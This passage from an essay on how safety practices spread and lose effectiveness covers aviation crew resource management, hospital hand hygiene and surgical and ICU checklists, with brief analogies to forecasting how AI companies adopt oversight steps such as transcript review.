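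The FAA had proposed a minimum number of hours but dropped it after airlines objected. United called the idea of programmed hours "bankrupt". The FAA would instead judge each course by whether it met its objectives. GAO then found that inspectors had no standard for judging this outside the AQP. One inspector had approved a course because the airline had a good safety record and "would probably establish a good program". When GAO recommended measurable criteria, the FAA answered that scientists had not yet developed valid ones.

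### From charm school to error management

The content of the courses changed throughout this period. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm (1999), in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, divide them into five generations:

1. Management style, from 1981. Courses tried to make captains less authoritarian and junior crew more assertive.
2. Teamwork in the cockpit, from about 1986. Courses covered briefings, stress, decision-making and keeping track of the aircraft's situation. "Cockpit" resource management became "crew" resource management.
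3. The whole airline, from the early 1990s. Flight attendants, dispatchers and maintenance staff joined in, and pilots learned to manage automated flight controls.
4. Integration, under the AQP. Airlines built CRM into technical training and added specific behaviours to checklists.
5. Error management, from the late 1990s. Courses treated mistakes as inevitable and taught crews to avoid them, catch them, or limit the damage.

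United had developed its first course with consultants who trained corporate managers, and modelled it on the Managerial Grid, a seminar in which participants diagnose their own management style. Other early courses used psychological tests and games unrelated to flying, such as "Lost on the Moon", in which players rank supplies by their value for survival. These courses gave general advice about dealing with people but did not define what a pilot should do in a cockpit. Some pilots called the courses "charm school" or complained that they were attempts to manipulate pilots' personalities.

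Pilots accepted the teamwork courses more readily because these dealt with flight operations, though many still complained of "psycho-babble" and disliked words such as "synergy". Helmreich and colleagues suspected that the later expansion to other staff diluted the original aim of reducing errors. When they asked crews what CRM was, they typically answered that it was training to help them work together better, without mentioning why that mattered.

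Error management restored the reason for the training, since few pilots could deny that mistakes happen. For example, a pilot might type the wrong position into the flight computer, which could steer the aircraft into a hillside. A careful briefing may prevent the mistake, a cross-check may catch it before the entry takes effect, and monitoring the aircraft's position may reveal it in time to climb. The approach also required airlines to stop punishing honest errors. American Airlines' confidential reporting system received nearly 6,000 reports in two years. Continental put all of its pilots through a new basic course, but in 1999 Helmreich and colleagues had no results from it yet.

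### Pilots who rejected it, and attitudes that faded

A small group of pilots at every airline rejected the training. Their colleagues knew who they were and called them cowboys or, in Australia, drongos. Remedial courses did little for them. An earlier paper, *How Effective is Cockpit Resource Management Training* (Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues, 1990), reported a "boomerang" effect, in which some participants' attitudes moved the wrong way. Among 1,371 people at one airline, about 3% moved against the training on communication, about 3% on the captain's responsibilities, and 15% on whether stress affects their own performance. Among 882 members of a US Air Force command, the figures were 11%, 14% and 17% respectively.

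The FAA warned in its 2001 guidance that attitudes tend to return to their former levels without refresher training. Helmreich and colleagues found that attitudes had slipped somewhat several years after the first course, even at airlines that provided refreshers. They suggested that managers had not supported the training, or that check airmen, the senior pilots who test other pilots, had not reinforced it.

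Courses bought from another airline also had less effect than those an airline developed for itself, and American courses had even less effect abroad. In countries where people are reluctant to question a superior, telling a first officer to challenge the captain achieved little. Copying therefore spread the training quickly but with weaker results.

### Evidence that it works

Most of the evidence comes from attitude surveys. The Texas group wrote a 25-item questionnaire on cockpit management and collected over 10,000 responses. The answers correctly classified more than 90% of the pilots whom check airmen had separately rated effective or ineffective, so they were related to performance in flight. Scores rose significantly after initial training. But pilots who give the approved answers at the end of a course may not act on them a year later.

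Observing crews is a better test. Researchers trained check airmen to rate crews in simulators and on ordinary flights. By 1999 Helmreich and colleagues had concluded that courses with LOFT and refreshers changed behaviour as intended. The ratings had problems, though. At one organisation a third of the raters used only two points on a five-point scale, and one of them gave all 32 crews a 3. At another, crews with CRM training scored significantly lower than crews without it. That organisation had given its check airmen no guidance on evaluating CRM, and many of its simulator instructors seemed to disagree with what the course taught.

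This research also depends heavily on one group, which designed both the questionnaire and the rating form. Other studies are often weaker. *Airline Pilots' Perceptions of and Experiences in Crew Resource Management (CRM) Training*, a survey report, criticises many of them for using tiny samples, trainees from a single airline or poor designs.

Nobody has shown that crew resource management training reduces accidents, because there are too few accidents to measure the effect. Brunetti reports a projection that failures of cockpit coordination would cause 11.9 accidents at larger US airlines over ten years. If training prevented a third of them, there would be about eight. Even if training had no effect, there would be eight or fewer about 16% of the time, so a large benefit would be hard to distinguish from chance. Any decline would also be hard to attribute to training, because airlines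 introduced better simulators, ground-proximity warnings and TCAS over the same decades.

Accident reports do show that the problem was real. GAO examined 169 accidents at the ten major airlines from 1983 to 1995 and found about 15 in which pilots had not followed CRM principles. In a 1994 crash that killed 37 people at Charlotte, North Carolina, a disoriented captain ordered the first officer to push the nose down, and the first officer did not question the order. Such cases cannot show how many crashes the training prevented.

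The FAA required CRM without that proof. The Small Business Administration objected that the agency had assumed CRM would prevent every accident caused by poor coordination. The FAA replied that the requirement for commuter airlines would pay for itself even if it delivered only 4% of the estimated benefits. Requiring a cheap measure against a very expensive accident can be reasonable on modest evidence, but it leaves forecasters with no date of convincing proof from which to measure the adoption lag.

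### Counting adopters when the practice changes

Republic Airlines began CRM training in 1983, two years after United introduced a week-long course under the same general name. A survey in 1983 would have counted Republic as an adopter, but two of its pilots each received only 3.5 hours in a classroom. After Republic merged into Northwest, the two were flying Northwest flight 255 when it crashed on take-off from Detroit on August 16, 1987, killing 156 people. Neither had received any further CRM training. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1988), the NTSB judged their training deficient and urged airlines to add practice for whole crews in simulators or aircraft.

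Even on a single date, the number of adopters depends on the definition. For the ten major airlines in September 1997, GAO's figures give:

| Definition of adoption | Airlines |
|---|---|
| Teaches CRM in a classroom | 10 of 10 |
| Has joined the AQP | 8 of 10 |
| Has begun training pilots under the AQP | 3 of 10 |
| Trains all of its pilots under the AQP | 0 of 10 |

The lower rows slightly understate how common good training was, since an airline could combine CRM with simulator practice outside the AQP. An adoption curve through "some airlines" in 1988 and ten of ten in 1997 would still mix different practices. Some airlines were teaching the older teamwork courses in the late 1990s, so an early adopter could have less up-to-date training than a later one.

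Alignment methods change faster than pilot training, so a company using "chain-of-thought monitoring" in 2030 may be doing something quite different from one that used it in 2026. As with antilock brakes, the forecast question should name the parts of the method that provide the protection. For CRM, those would be practice with a full crew, regular refreshers and instructors who support the training. For monitoring, they might be review of whatever the monitor flags, by someone who can stop the work.

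## Hand hygiene in hospitals and the limits of accepted evidence

Airlines meant different things by crew resource management, which made its adopters hard to count. Hand hygiene, meaning washing with soap or rubbing in an alcohol disinfectant, is much simpler. But staff have to repeat it for every patient, and in many hospitals they skip it about half the time, almost 180 years after the first strong evidence that it saves lives.

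### Semmelweis and the two clinics

In the 1840s the Vienna maternity hospital was the largest in the world. It had two clinics, the first staffed by doctors and medical students and the second by midwives. The clinics took turns admitting women, mostly on alternate days, so neither could pick the easier cases. From 1840 to 1846 the first clinic lost 98.4 mothers per 1,000 births and the second lost 36.2, according to Irvine Loudon's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis’ studies of death in childbirth* in the James Lind Library. Nearly all of these mothers died of childbed fever, an infection of the birth canal.

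Ignaz Semmelweis, a young Hungarian doctor, joined the first clinic in 1846. Students there began the day by dissecting women who had died of the fever, then examined women in labour without washing their hands. The midwives did no dissections. When the pathologist Jakob Kolletschka died from a finger wound he had received at an autopsy, his body showed the same damage as the women's. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying matter from corpses into the ward. In mid-May 1847 he began requiring everyone to wash in a chlorine solution before entering it. His own figures for the first clinic show what followed:

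| Period | Births | Deaths from childbed fever | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1847 | 311 | 10 | 3.2% |
| February | 312 | 6 | 1.9% |
| March | 305 | 11 | 3.6% |
| April | 312 | 57 | 18.3% |
| May (washing starts) | 294 | 36 | 12.2% |
| June | 268 | 6 | 2.2% |
| July | 250 | 3 | 1.2% |
| August | 264 | 5 | 1.9% |
| September | 262 | 12 | 4.6% |
| October | 278 | 11 | 4.0% |
| November | 246 | 11 | 4.5% |
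| December | 273 | 8 | 2.9% |
| All of 1848 | 3,556 | 45 | 1.3% |

Deaths fell steeply between April and June, but they had also been low from January to March, before handwashing began. Semmelweis explained that few doctors and students had visited the morgue that winter, and that he had started dissecting every morning after he returned to the clinic in late March.

In October, during the autumn rise, doctors began their rounds with a woman who had an infected cancer of the uterus, and 11 of the 12 women they examined after her developed the fever (Kadar and Croft, 2020, *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*). This led Semmelweis to require staff to wash between patients as well. In 1848 the first clinic's death rate matched that of the midwives' clinic.

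### Why his colleagues resisted

Doctors did not yet know that bacteria cause disease, so Semmelweis could not explain how traces of a corpse might kill. Professor Levy of Copenhagen argued that too little matter stayed under a doctor's fingernails to do so, and that the figures might be due to chance. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), who describe this exchange in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, also stress that the theory accused doctors. Accepting it meant admitting that they had killed thousands of women and that midwives were safer. Semmelweis blamed himself too, writing that only God knew how many patients he had sent to an early grave.

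Kadar and Croft think another objection mattered most. After Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg, published the clinic's yearly figures in 1849, an editorial in a Paris medical journal accepted that deaths had fallen but not that washing was the cause, because epidemics of childbed fever came and went unpredictably. This worry was reasonable, since in 1841 alone the first clinic's monthly death rate had ranged from under 1% to over 22%. The best answer to it is the comparison with the midwives' clinic. The first clinic had a higher death rate than the midwives' clinic every year from 1841 to 1846, and the end of an epidemic would not have closed that gap.

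Other doctors also got a poor account of the results. Ferdinand von Hebra, a colleague who supported Semmelweis, announced them in an editorial in December 1847. He compared a death rate of 18% before washing with 2.45% after it, but the first figure came from April and May, the two worst months of the year. Semmelweis waited 13 years to publish his treatise of more than 500 pages, many of which attack his critics.

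Lynøe and colleagues add that a misprint, 912 births in February 1847 instead of 312, made the death rate before handwashing look like 5.6% when it was 7.8%. But they found the misprint in the treatise, so it is hard to see how it could have misled anyone in 1847.

### What happened after he left

After Semmelweis left Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus, the death rate in the first clinic stayed close to his average, contrary to the popular story that the doctors dismissed him, stopped washing and let the women die. Jadraque and Carter (2017) checked that story against the hospital's records in *What happened at Vienna’s Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis’s contract as Assistant*. Although Carl Braun, who replaced Semmelweis in 1849, bitterly opposed his theory, the clinic had only 66 more deaths from April 1849 to the end of 1853 than it would have had at Semmelweis's average rate. A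 return to the 1846 rate would have meant about 2,208 more.

Braun therefore probably kept the chlorine wash. He listed 30 possible causes of childbed fever and gave nearly a third of his discussion to number 28, matter from corpses. He objected to Semmelweis's claim that decaying matter was the only cause, a claim that went against how doctors of the time thought about disease. Johannes Klein, who ran the clinic, had political reasons to want Semmelweis gone, because younger professors were using Semmelweis's results to weaken Klein.

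Historians still disagree about how well the doctors' clinic kept up handwashing. Lynøe and colleagues believe the clinic continued it half-heartedly, and note that its death rate reached 9.1% in 1854. But the rate in the midwives' clinic also rose that year, to 6.2%, so careless doctors probably explain only part of the increase.

Lynøe and colleagues write that many doctors at other hospitals adopted the handwashing even though they rejected the theory. Loudon, by contrast, thinks that Semmelweis had very little effect on obstetrics, which made antisepsis routine only in the 1880s, after surgeons had done so. Measured from 1847, the adoption lag is therefore close to zero for one clinic and at least 33 years for the profession.

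### Compliance when nobody disputes the evidence

Health authorities now regard hand hygiene as one of the most important ways to prevent hospital infections, and it costs very little. Compliance, the share of occasions on which staff clean their hands when they should, is still poor. Erasmus, Daha and colleagues (2010), in *Systematic review of studies on compliance with hand hygiene guidelines*, collected 96 studies from industrialised countries and found a median of 40%, with 32% for doctors and 48% for nurses. Many of the studies had weak methods, and about two-thirds came from intensive care, where compliance was lower than elsewhere.

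Staff cleaned their hands before touching a patient on 21% of occasions and afterwards on 47%. Cleaning beforehand protects only the patient, while cleaning afterwards also protects the worker. Hands are also more likely to feel dirty after contact, so self-protection may not fully explain the difference.

The World Health Organization (WHO) tells staff to clean their hands at five moments:

1. before touching a patient;
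2. before a clean or sterile procedure, such as inserting a catheter;
3. after possible contact with body fluids;
4. after touching a patient;
5. after touching the patient's surroundings.

In 2005 the WHO also launched a multimodal strategy that combines bedside supplies, training, monitoring with feedback, reminders and visible support from the institution.

The best-known evidence for this approach comes from a teaching hospital in Geneva that began its campaign in the 1990s. *Effectiveness of a hospital-wide programme to improve compliance with hand hygiene* (Pittet et al., 2000) reports seven surveys covering more than 20,000 occasions for hand hygiene. Compliance rose from 48% in 1994 to 66% in 1997. Washing with soap stayed level, and the gain came from alcohol rub, which the hospital had promoted for use at the bedside. The share of patients with a hospital infection fell from 16.9%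 to 9.9% by 1998. Doctors' compliance remained poor throughout. The study had no comparison hospital, so the Paris editorial's objection applies here too.

### Before and after the pandemic

COVID-19 gave hospital staff a strong personal reason to clean their hands, and compliance rose. The later trend varied between hospitals. *Hand hygiene after the COVID-19 pandemic* describes one hospital where compliance fell from 90.3% to 82.6% while infections increased. The hospital already had automatic dispensers and annual training, and it published its compliance rate every quarter. The researchers suspect that staff became less worried as news coverage of the pandemic declined.

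De Morais, Saalfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the COVID-19 legacy on hand hygiene*, found a small lasting gain in three intensive care units in southern Brazil. Covert observers recorded 61% compliance in 2017–18 and 66% between late 2021 and 2024. Doctors stayed at about 70%, slightly above nurses, the reverse of the older pattern. Compliance varied widely by quarter, from 87.8% in April–June 2022 to 53.7% in April–June 2024, though some quarters had few observations. In the adult unit, staff cleaned their hands 50% of the time before touching a patient and 81% afterwards.

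Tunisian hospitals started from a lower level. *From Knowledge to Practice* (2025) reports that hand hygiene compliance rose from 21% in 2019 to 40% in 2023 under the WHO strategy, against a target of 80%. At that pace, reaching the target would take about eight more years. Compliance before sterile procedures, where a lapse is especially dangerous, fell from 52% to 37%.

### Counting when nobody is watching

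Most of these figures come from observers who stand in a ward and count how often staff clean their hands. Staff do so more often when they notice the observers, an example of the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know someone is watching. In interviews reported in *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, one infection-control worker described a nurse walking into an intensive care room to warn colleagues that auditors were outside. In hospitals that used students as auditors, staff worked out who they were after about a month.

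Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*. They fitted two intensive care rooms in São Paulo with electronic hand-rub dispensers and an infrared camera on the ceiling. Software identified each time a worker touched the patient or equipment, and the dispensers recorded whether the worker had used the rub. In the second half of 2020, two doctors also observed the workers for up to 15 minutes a day. The doctors dressed for work and, if anyone asked, said they were looking for problems in the unit.

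The doctors recorded 64.7% hand hygiene compliance. The electronic system recorded 70.6% during the same minutes, so the two methods agreed fairly well. The system recorded 40.3% the rest of the time, based on 26,421 occasions. The fairest comparison uses the electronic system for both periods, which gives a gap of about 30 points.

Some of that gap may have other causes. The system ran all night, when staffing and workload differ, and it missed people who washed with soap, though more than 90% of hand cleaning in the unit used alcohol gel. It also malfunctioned often during validation. But other studies also found large differences. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites one in which compliance was three times as high under observation as when measured by an electronic system.

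| Setting | With an observer | Without one, or by a more accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| São Paulo intensive care, 2020 | 70.6% | 40.3% |
| US hospitals in a Joint Commission project, 2009 | 85% | 48% |
| Intensive care in Jena, Germany, 2013–14 | 21 hand cleanings an hour | 8 an hour |

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, ran the second study, and Casaroto and colleagues cite its results. The Jena figures come from *Quantifying the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance* (Hagel and colleagues, 2015).

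The increase in dispenser use also faded soon after auditors left the two transplant wards tracked in *Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski, 2020).

Staff report even higher compliance when asked about their own behaviour. Pierce and Kelsey (2026) surveyed 432 people across nine North Carolina hospitals where audited rates had fallen since the pandemic. On average, respondents put their own compliance at 96.1% and their colleagues' at 89.3%. The abstract is filed under the unrelated title *Chlorine Dioxide Versus Automated Vaporized Hydrogen Peroxide for High-Level Disinfection*.

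### What raised compliance and how long it lasted

Compliance improved most clearly when hand hygiene took less time. In the studies that Erasmus, Daha and colleagues reviewed, compliance was usually higher after a hospital introduced alcohol rub and where supplies were within reach, and lower when staff were busy. Geneva's experience fits both findings, since rubbing in alcohol is quicker than walking to a sink. In *Improving compliance with hand hygiene in hospitals*, Pittet (2000) considered easy access and skin lotion prerequisites, and concluded that no earlier intervention had produced a lasting improvement.

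In her thesis, *Compliance to Hand Hygiene Guidelines in Hospital Care*, Erasmus (2012) summarises a review of other measures to improve hand hygiene. The review found that training had only short-term effects, reminders had a modest but lasting effect, and feedback on performance worked only while managers kept giving it.

Norms also matter, though the evidence for this is weaker. A qualitative study in Erasmus's thesis attributed poor hand hygiene partly to a lack of good role models and partly to a lack of convincing evidence that it prevents the spread of infections between patients. Evidently, some hospital staff remained unconvinced even after the evidence was officially accepted. A senior doctor who does not clean their hands can also undo some of the training, much as sceptical instructors weakened crew resource management.

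### Steps that AI staff must repeat by hand

Some safety work at an AI company resembles hand hygiene. Engineers may have to read the transcripts that a monitor flags, or check what an AI agent can access before starting it on a task. A company can announce such a rule, but it never finishes adopting it, because engineers can skip the step each time. Engineers also have more reason to check for damage to their own code than for harm to strangers, just as nurses are more likely to clean their hands after touching a patient than before.

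The real rate of compliance is:

R = w × A + (1 − w) × U

- w is the share of occasions that someone audits.
- A is compliance on those occasions.
- U is compliance on all the others.

In the São Paulo rooms, the doctors watched about 2% of the occasions, so the real rate, R, was 0.02 × 65% + 0.98 × 40%, or roughly 41%. When audits are rare, R is almost the same as U, the rate auditors never see.

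Suppose a forecaster gives a company a 60% chance of requiring staff to read every flagged transcript by the end of 2028, and expects audits to show 90% compliance. Multiplying gives a 54% chance that someone reads a particular dangerous transcript. In São Paulo, hand hygiene compliance was 70.6% with an observer and 40.3% without one, or 57% of the observed rate. If the same ratio held at the company, real compliance would be about 51% and the chance would fall to 31%. Nobody has measured the ratio for AI staff, so this calculation shows only that the 54% estimate may be too high.

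AI companies have an advantage over hospitals because their software can log every occasion when a safety step is due, at almost no cost. But these logs share a weakness with electronic dispensers, which record that someone took a dose of hand rub but not how well they rubbed it in. A log can similarly show that an engineer clicked "reviewed" without showing whether they read anything.

Shortening a safety step should help, as alcohol rub did with hand hygiene. Engineers should keep doing a check for longer if it takes 20 seconds in a tool they already use than if it needs a separate form. Automating the step would remove the compliance problem if the automatic check is good enough. If people still have to do it, the forecaster should look for a compliance figure from complete logs, taken at least a year after the rule began and during a busy period before a release. An audit from the first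 month will nearly always show higher compliance.

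## Checklists in surgery and intensive care

Intensive care units use a checklist, starting with hand washing, when a doctor inserts a central line, a narrow tube that enters a large vein and ends close to the heart. The WHO published a longer checklist, for surgery, in 2008. Hospitals adopted both within a few years of the first good results, much faster than airlines or carmakers adopted most safety measures. But many later adopters gained much less from the checklists than the first hospitals had.

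### What the checklists contain

Doctors use a central line to give drugs and fluids, but it also gives bacteria a way into the blood. The checklist has five steps:

1. Wash your hands.
2. Use full-barrier precautions, meaning sterile drapes over the patient and protective clothing for the doctor.
3. Clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, a disinfectant.
4. Avoid the vein in the groin if possible.
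5. Remove the line once the patient no longer needs it.

The surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud during three pauses.

| Pause | Items |
|---|---|
| Before anaesthesia (7) | Patient's identity, operation and consent; mark on the site; anaesthesia machine and drugs; working pulse oximeter; allergies; breathing risks; risk of heavy blood loss |
| Before the first cut (7) | Introductions by name and role; patient, operation and site; antibiotics within the last hour; surgeon's concerns; anaesthetist's concerns; nurses' concerns; scans on display |
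| Before the patient leaves (5) | Name of the operation; count of instruments, sponges and needles; specimen labels; equipment problems; concerns about recovery |

The WHO (2009) manual puts one person, often a nurse, in charge of the checklist. That person should stop the team from moving on until it has dealt with every step, which the manual acknowledges may irritate colleagues. Many of the steps were already routine in much of the world, but teams rarely completed all of them.

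### The Michigan project

Michigan's hospital association and researchers from Johns Hopkins University launched an ICU safety project in October 2003. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham et al., 2006) reports data from 103 units, nearly all in Michigan, where they held 85% of the state's ICU beds. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of central-line use to 1.4 by 16 to 18 months after the units began the project. After adjusting for hospital size and type, the researchers put the reduction at 66%.

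The study had no comparison group, because every unit wanted to take part and choose its own starting date. Nearly half of the units supplied no figures from before they started, but the 53 units with continuous data had an even larger fall of 85%. Later studies with comparison groups suggest that much of the effect was real. One found that deaths in hospital fell more in 95 of the project's hospitals than in 364 others in the region, although deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. A randomised trial outside Michigan found that infections fell faster in hospitals using the programme than in those without it.

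The checklist was only one part of the project. Each unit appointed a doctor and a nurse to lead the work, put all the supplies for a central line on one cart, and received regular reports on its infections. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. The researchers also wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine. At the start, 19% of the hospitals included it in their central-line kits. Six weeks after the letter, 64% had it on their carts.

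Pronovost and colleagues did not test the parts of their intervention separately. Pronovost told American Medical News (2007) that greater attention to infections, rather than the specific steps, might explain the result. Yet the editorial published with the study recommended wide adoption of the five steps, which were cheap and the easiest part for other hospitals to copy.

### The eight-hospital study of surgery

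Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the WHO checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

This study also lacked a comparison group and was short. Each hospital began collecting the second set of data in the first week of using the checklist and usually finished within three months. Most of the fall in deaths came from the four hospitals in poorer countries, where the rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the richer countries it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been due to chance.

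The researchers also tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, too small an improvement to explain the whole fall in deaths. If every death before the checklist had been among the 65.8% of patients who missed a step, that group's death rate would have been 2.3%. Even under this extreme assumption, shrinking the group to 43.3% of patients would have lowered overall deaths only to about 1.0%, not the observed 0.8%. Something else must have helped. Teams may have talked to each other more, or completed more steps without completing all six. An existing trend or chance may also have played a part.

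### How fast hospitals adopted them

The Michigan units adopted the central-line programme although no law required it. Forty of the 103 began between March and May 2004, 75 had begun by the end of August, and 92 by the end of November. These figures cover only units that took part. Another 34 Michigan hospitals did not take part, and most of them had fewer than 100 beds. In 2009 Spain began a similar programme in 192 ICUs, and England began one that eventually included 96% of its units.

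Governments moved even faster on surgery. The WHO launched its checklist in June 2008, and by January 2009 the United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had national programmes, according to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). That same month, Haynes and colleagues published their results, and the National Patient Safety Agency, a British government body, ordered hospitals in England and Wales to use the checklist. *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery* gives the deadline as February 2010, so the lag from published evidence to compulsory use was 13 months, compared with seven years for three-point seat belts.

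In 2011, *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* found only limited evidence that hospital checklists worked, and by then the British deadline had passed. Requiring a cheap measure before the evidence is strong can still be sensible, as it probably was with crew resource management.

Later figures depend on what counts as use. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a study from a Chilean hospital, cites a count of more than 4,100 hospitals that had introduced the surgical checklist, but only 1,790 of them, about 44%, were actively using it. Lifebox's *Checking In On the Checklist* reports that a decade after the launch, facilities in 70% of countries said they used it, and at least 20 health ministries had made it a national standard. The 70% figure is a share of countries, so a country where only a few hospitals use the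 checklist would count as much as one where all of them do.

### Ontario and the later surgical studies

Ontario required hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists from July 2010, and they reported using one in nearly every operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared deaths and complications at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each adopted a checklist. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

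Deaths fell by 8.5%, which was not statistically significant. The data were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklist may still have had an effect. But the data rule out a fall as large as the one in the eight-hospital study.

Other hospitals and countries have had mixed results with surgical checklists. The figures below come from three reviews of earlier work: the discussion in *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital*, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* (2016) and *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024).

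| Setting | Change in deaths after the checklist |
|---|---|
| Eight hospitals worldwide | Down 47% |
| All acute hospitals in Scotland | Down 36.6% |
| Australian study over five years | Down 23.3% |
| Italian study | Down 27% within 90 days, no difference within 30 |
| Ontario | Down 8.5%, not significant |
| British orthopaedic patients | 1.9% to 1.6%, not significant |
| US study of 6,935 patients | 0.9% to 1.0%, not significant |

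One explanation for Ontario's result is that staff ticked the boxes without discussing the items. If the checklist cuts deaths by 47% whenever a team uses it properly, a fall of 8.5% would mean that only about 18% of operations gained a proper checklist. This is possible because public reporting rewards completed forms. Catchpole (2015) points out that Airbus A319 checklists have no boxes to tick and need no signature. Each task is at most three words long, and a pilot can check it immediately.

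Ontario's hospitals may also have had less to gain from the checklist. Their death rate before adopting it was lower than the eight hospitals' rate after adopting it, although the two groups of patients differed. The benefit in the eight-hospital study was clearest in poorer countries.

Some defenders of the checklist argue that three months was too short for teams to learn a new way of working, but this cannot fully explain the difference, because most of the eight hospitals were followed for about as long. Those hospitals had more help, though, including a local leader, training, and a visit from the researchers.

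The strongest evidence of a lasting benefit comes from Scotland. Hospital admissions from 2000 to 2014 show that surgical deaths fell much faster while hospitals were introducing the checklist than before. Deaths among non-surgical patients showed no such improvement, so a general trend in Scottish hospitals probably does not explain the change. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

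### England's attempt to match Michigan

England's programme, Matching Michigan, ran from April 2009 to March 2011. The infection rate in adult ICUs fell by 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 days of central-line use, nearly equal to Michigan's final rate. But units joined in four groups at different times, and each new group started at about the rate the previous one had already reached, which revealed an underlying downward trend. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell just as quickly.

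Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, looked for the reason by observing 17 of the participating units and interviewing staff. They judged that the programme had transformed one unit, boosted existing work in five, and changed little in the other 11. Staff in only eight units understood that they should use the checklist during the insertion, and staff in only two consistently did so. Only three units displayed their infection rates for staff to see.

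Practice was mostly good, and staff in all 17 units knew the recommended steps, washed their hands consistently and routinely used chlorhexidine. The health department had been promoting nearly the same steps since 2007, and one senior doctor thought the only new requirement in Matching Michigan was to wear a hat. The existing trend therefore explains most of the English result better than failed copying does. If the researchers had looked only at the fall in infections, they would have credited the programme with improvements that hospitals were already making.

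The exception was a unit whose earlier attempts to improve had failed. When staff began counting infections, they found that their rate was high. A senior doctor asked experienced nurses to watch each insertion and interrupt mistakes, including those of senior doctors, and the unit's rate fell to zero. In other units, staff dismissed high rates as bad data, or a junior doctor copied a senior one who wore only gloves.

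Spain's results were closer to Michigan's. According to *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections*, the risk of infection in 192 Spanish units fell by 50% in 18 months. In the Spanish hospitals the study followed from 2007 to 2019, infections from other kinds of catheter rose on ordinary wards while ICU infections fell. This suggests that something specific to intensive care reduced infections there, though it does not show what.

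The work left English hospitals with one lasting benefit, a standard national surveillance system for infections. *Matching Michigan* had found large differences in how units detected and reported infections, so specialists from several disciplines began developing the system together in 2011. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, published in 2025, reports the first six years of national surveillance, from April 2017 to March 2023.

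### What Michigan changed besides the checklist

Popular accounts credited Michigan's success to a simple checklist. Two of the project's leaders and three social scientists wrote *Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) to correct this. The paper proposed several ways the wider programme had changed behaviour.

Forty units signed up at first, and peer pressure led others to ask to join as word spread. Staff then met at workshops of up to 500 people and joined regular conference calls, where they discussed problems such as colleagues who refused to follow the steps. The organisers told them about Josie King, an 18-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also showed how much infection rates varied between units, which made it harder to regard infections as unavoidable.

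Nurses gained the power to stop doctors, and neither group was comfortable with this at first. Doctors worried about looking stupid, and some complained that the project was "fomenting revolution among nurses". The organisers told nurses to call them if a doctor would not stop. No nurse ever called, but some found that threatening to call was enough to make a doctor stop.

The project could also put pressure on hospitals. If a unit did not send in its data, the organisers contacted the chief executive, and if that failed they asked the unit to withdraw, though no unit did. They let each unit write its own version of the checklist, provided it kept the main principles. The wording, which is the easiest thing to copy, was one of the few features they left open.

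This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues developed it after the project ended, partly from the leaders' recollections, and nobody had observed the units during the project. The randomised trial supports the programme as a whole but doesn't show which part mattered most. The single transformed unit in England fits the theory, since it combined local leadership, credible data and nurses who could interrupt.

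### What to record besides the adoption date

A cheap and visible measure can spread within a few years and lose the part that made it work. For each past case, a forecaster should therefore record more than the date of adoption:

- **Authority.** Could the person doing the check stop the work?
- **Timing.** Did staff use the checklist during the task, or fill it in afterwards?
- **Support.** Did adopters also get training, supplies, local leaders and feedback on results?
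- **Starting point.** How common was the harm beforehand, and was it already falling?
- **Source.** Did the figure for use come from the adopters themselves, from observers or from complete records?

*Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization* describes a scale for rating how well a surgical team carries out the checklist. Such ratings would be more informative than a count of completed forms, but most historical cases have nothing comparable.

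A safety checklist that AI developers complete before releasing a model could lose effectiveness in the same way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the review cuts serious incidents by 60% when the reviewer can delay the release, and by 5% when the reviewer only fills in a form. If 90% of developers adopt the review and a quarter of those give the reviewer that power, the average reduction is 0.9 × (0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 5%), or about 17%. Multiplying 90% adoption by the 60% effect would give 54%, about three times as much. Hospitals made the same error when they expected the Michigan form alone to produce Michigan's results.

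Counting checklists can also understate how safely units work, since most of the English units followed the recommended steps without using the checklist as intended. An AI company may likewise run equivalent checks under another name or have reduced the risk in some other way. The writer of a forecast question should specify whether such a company counts as an adopter.

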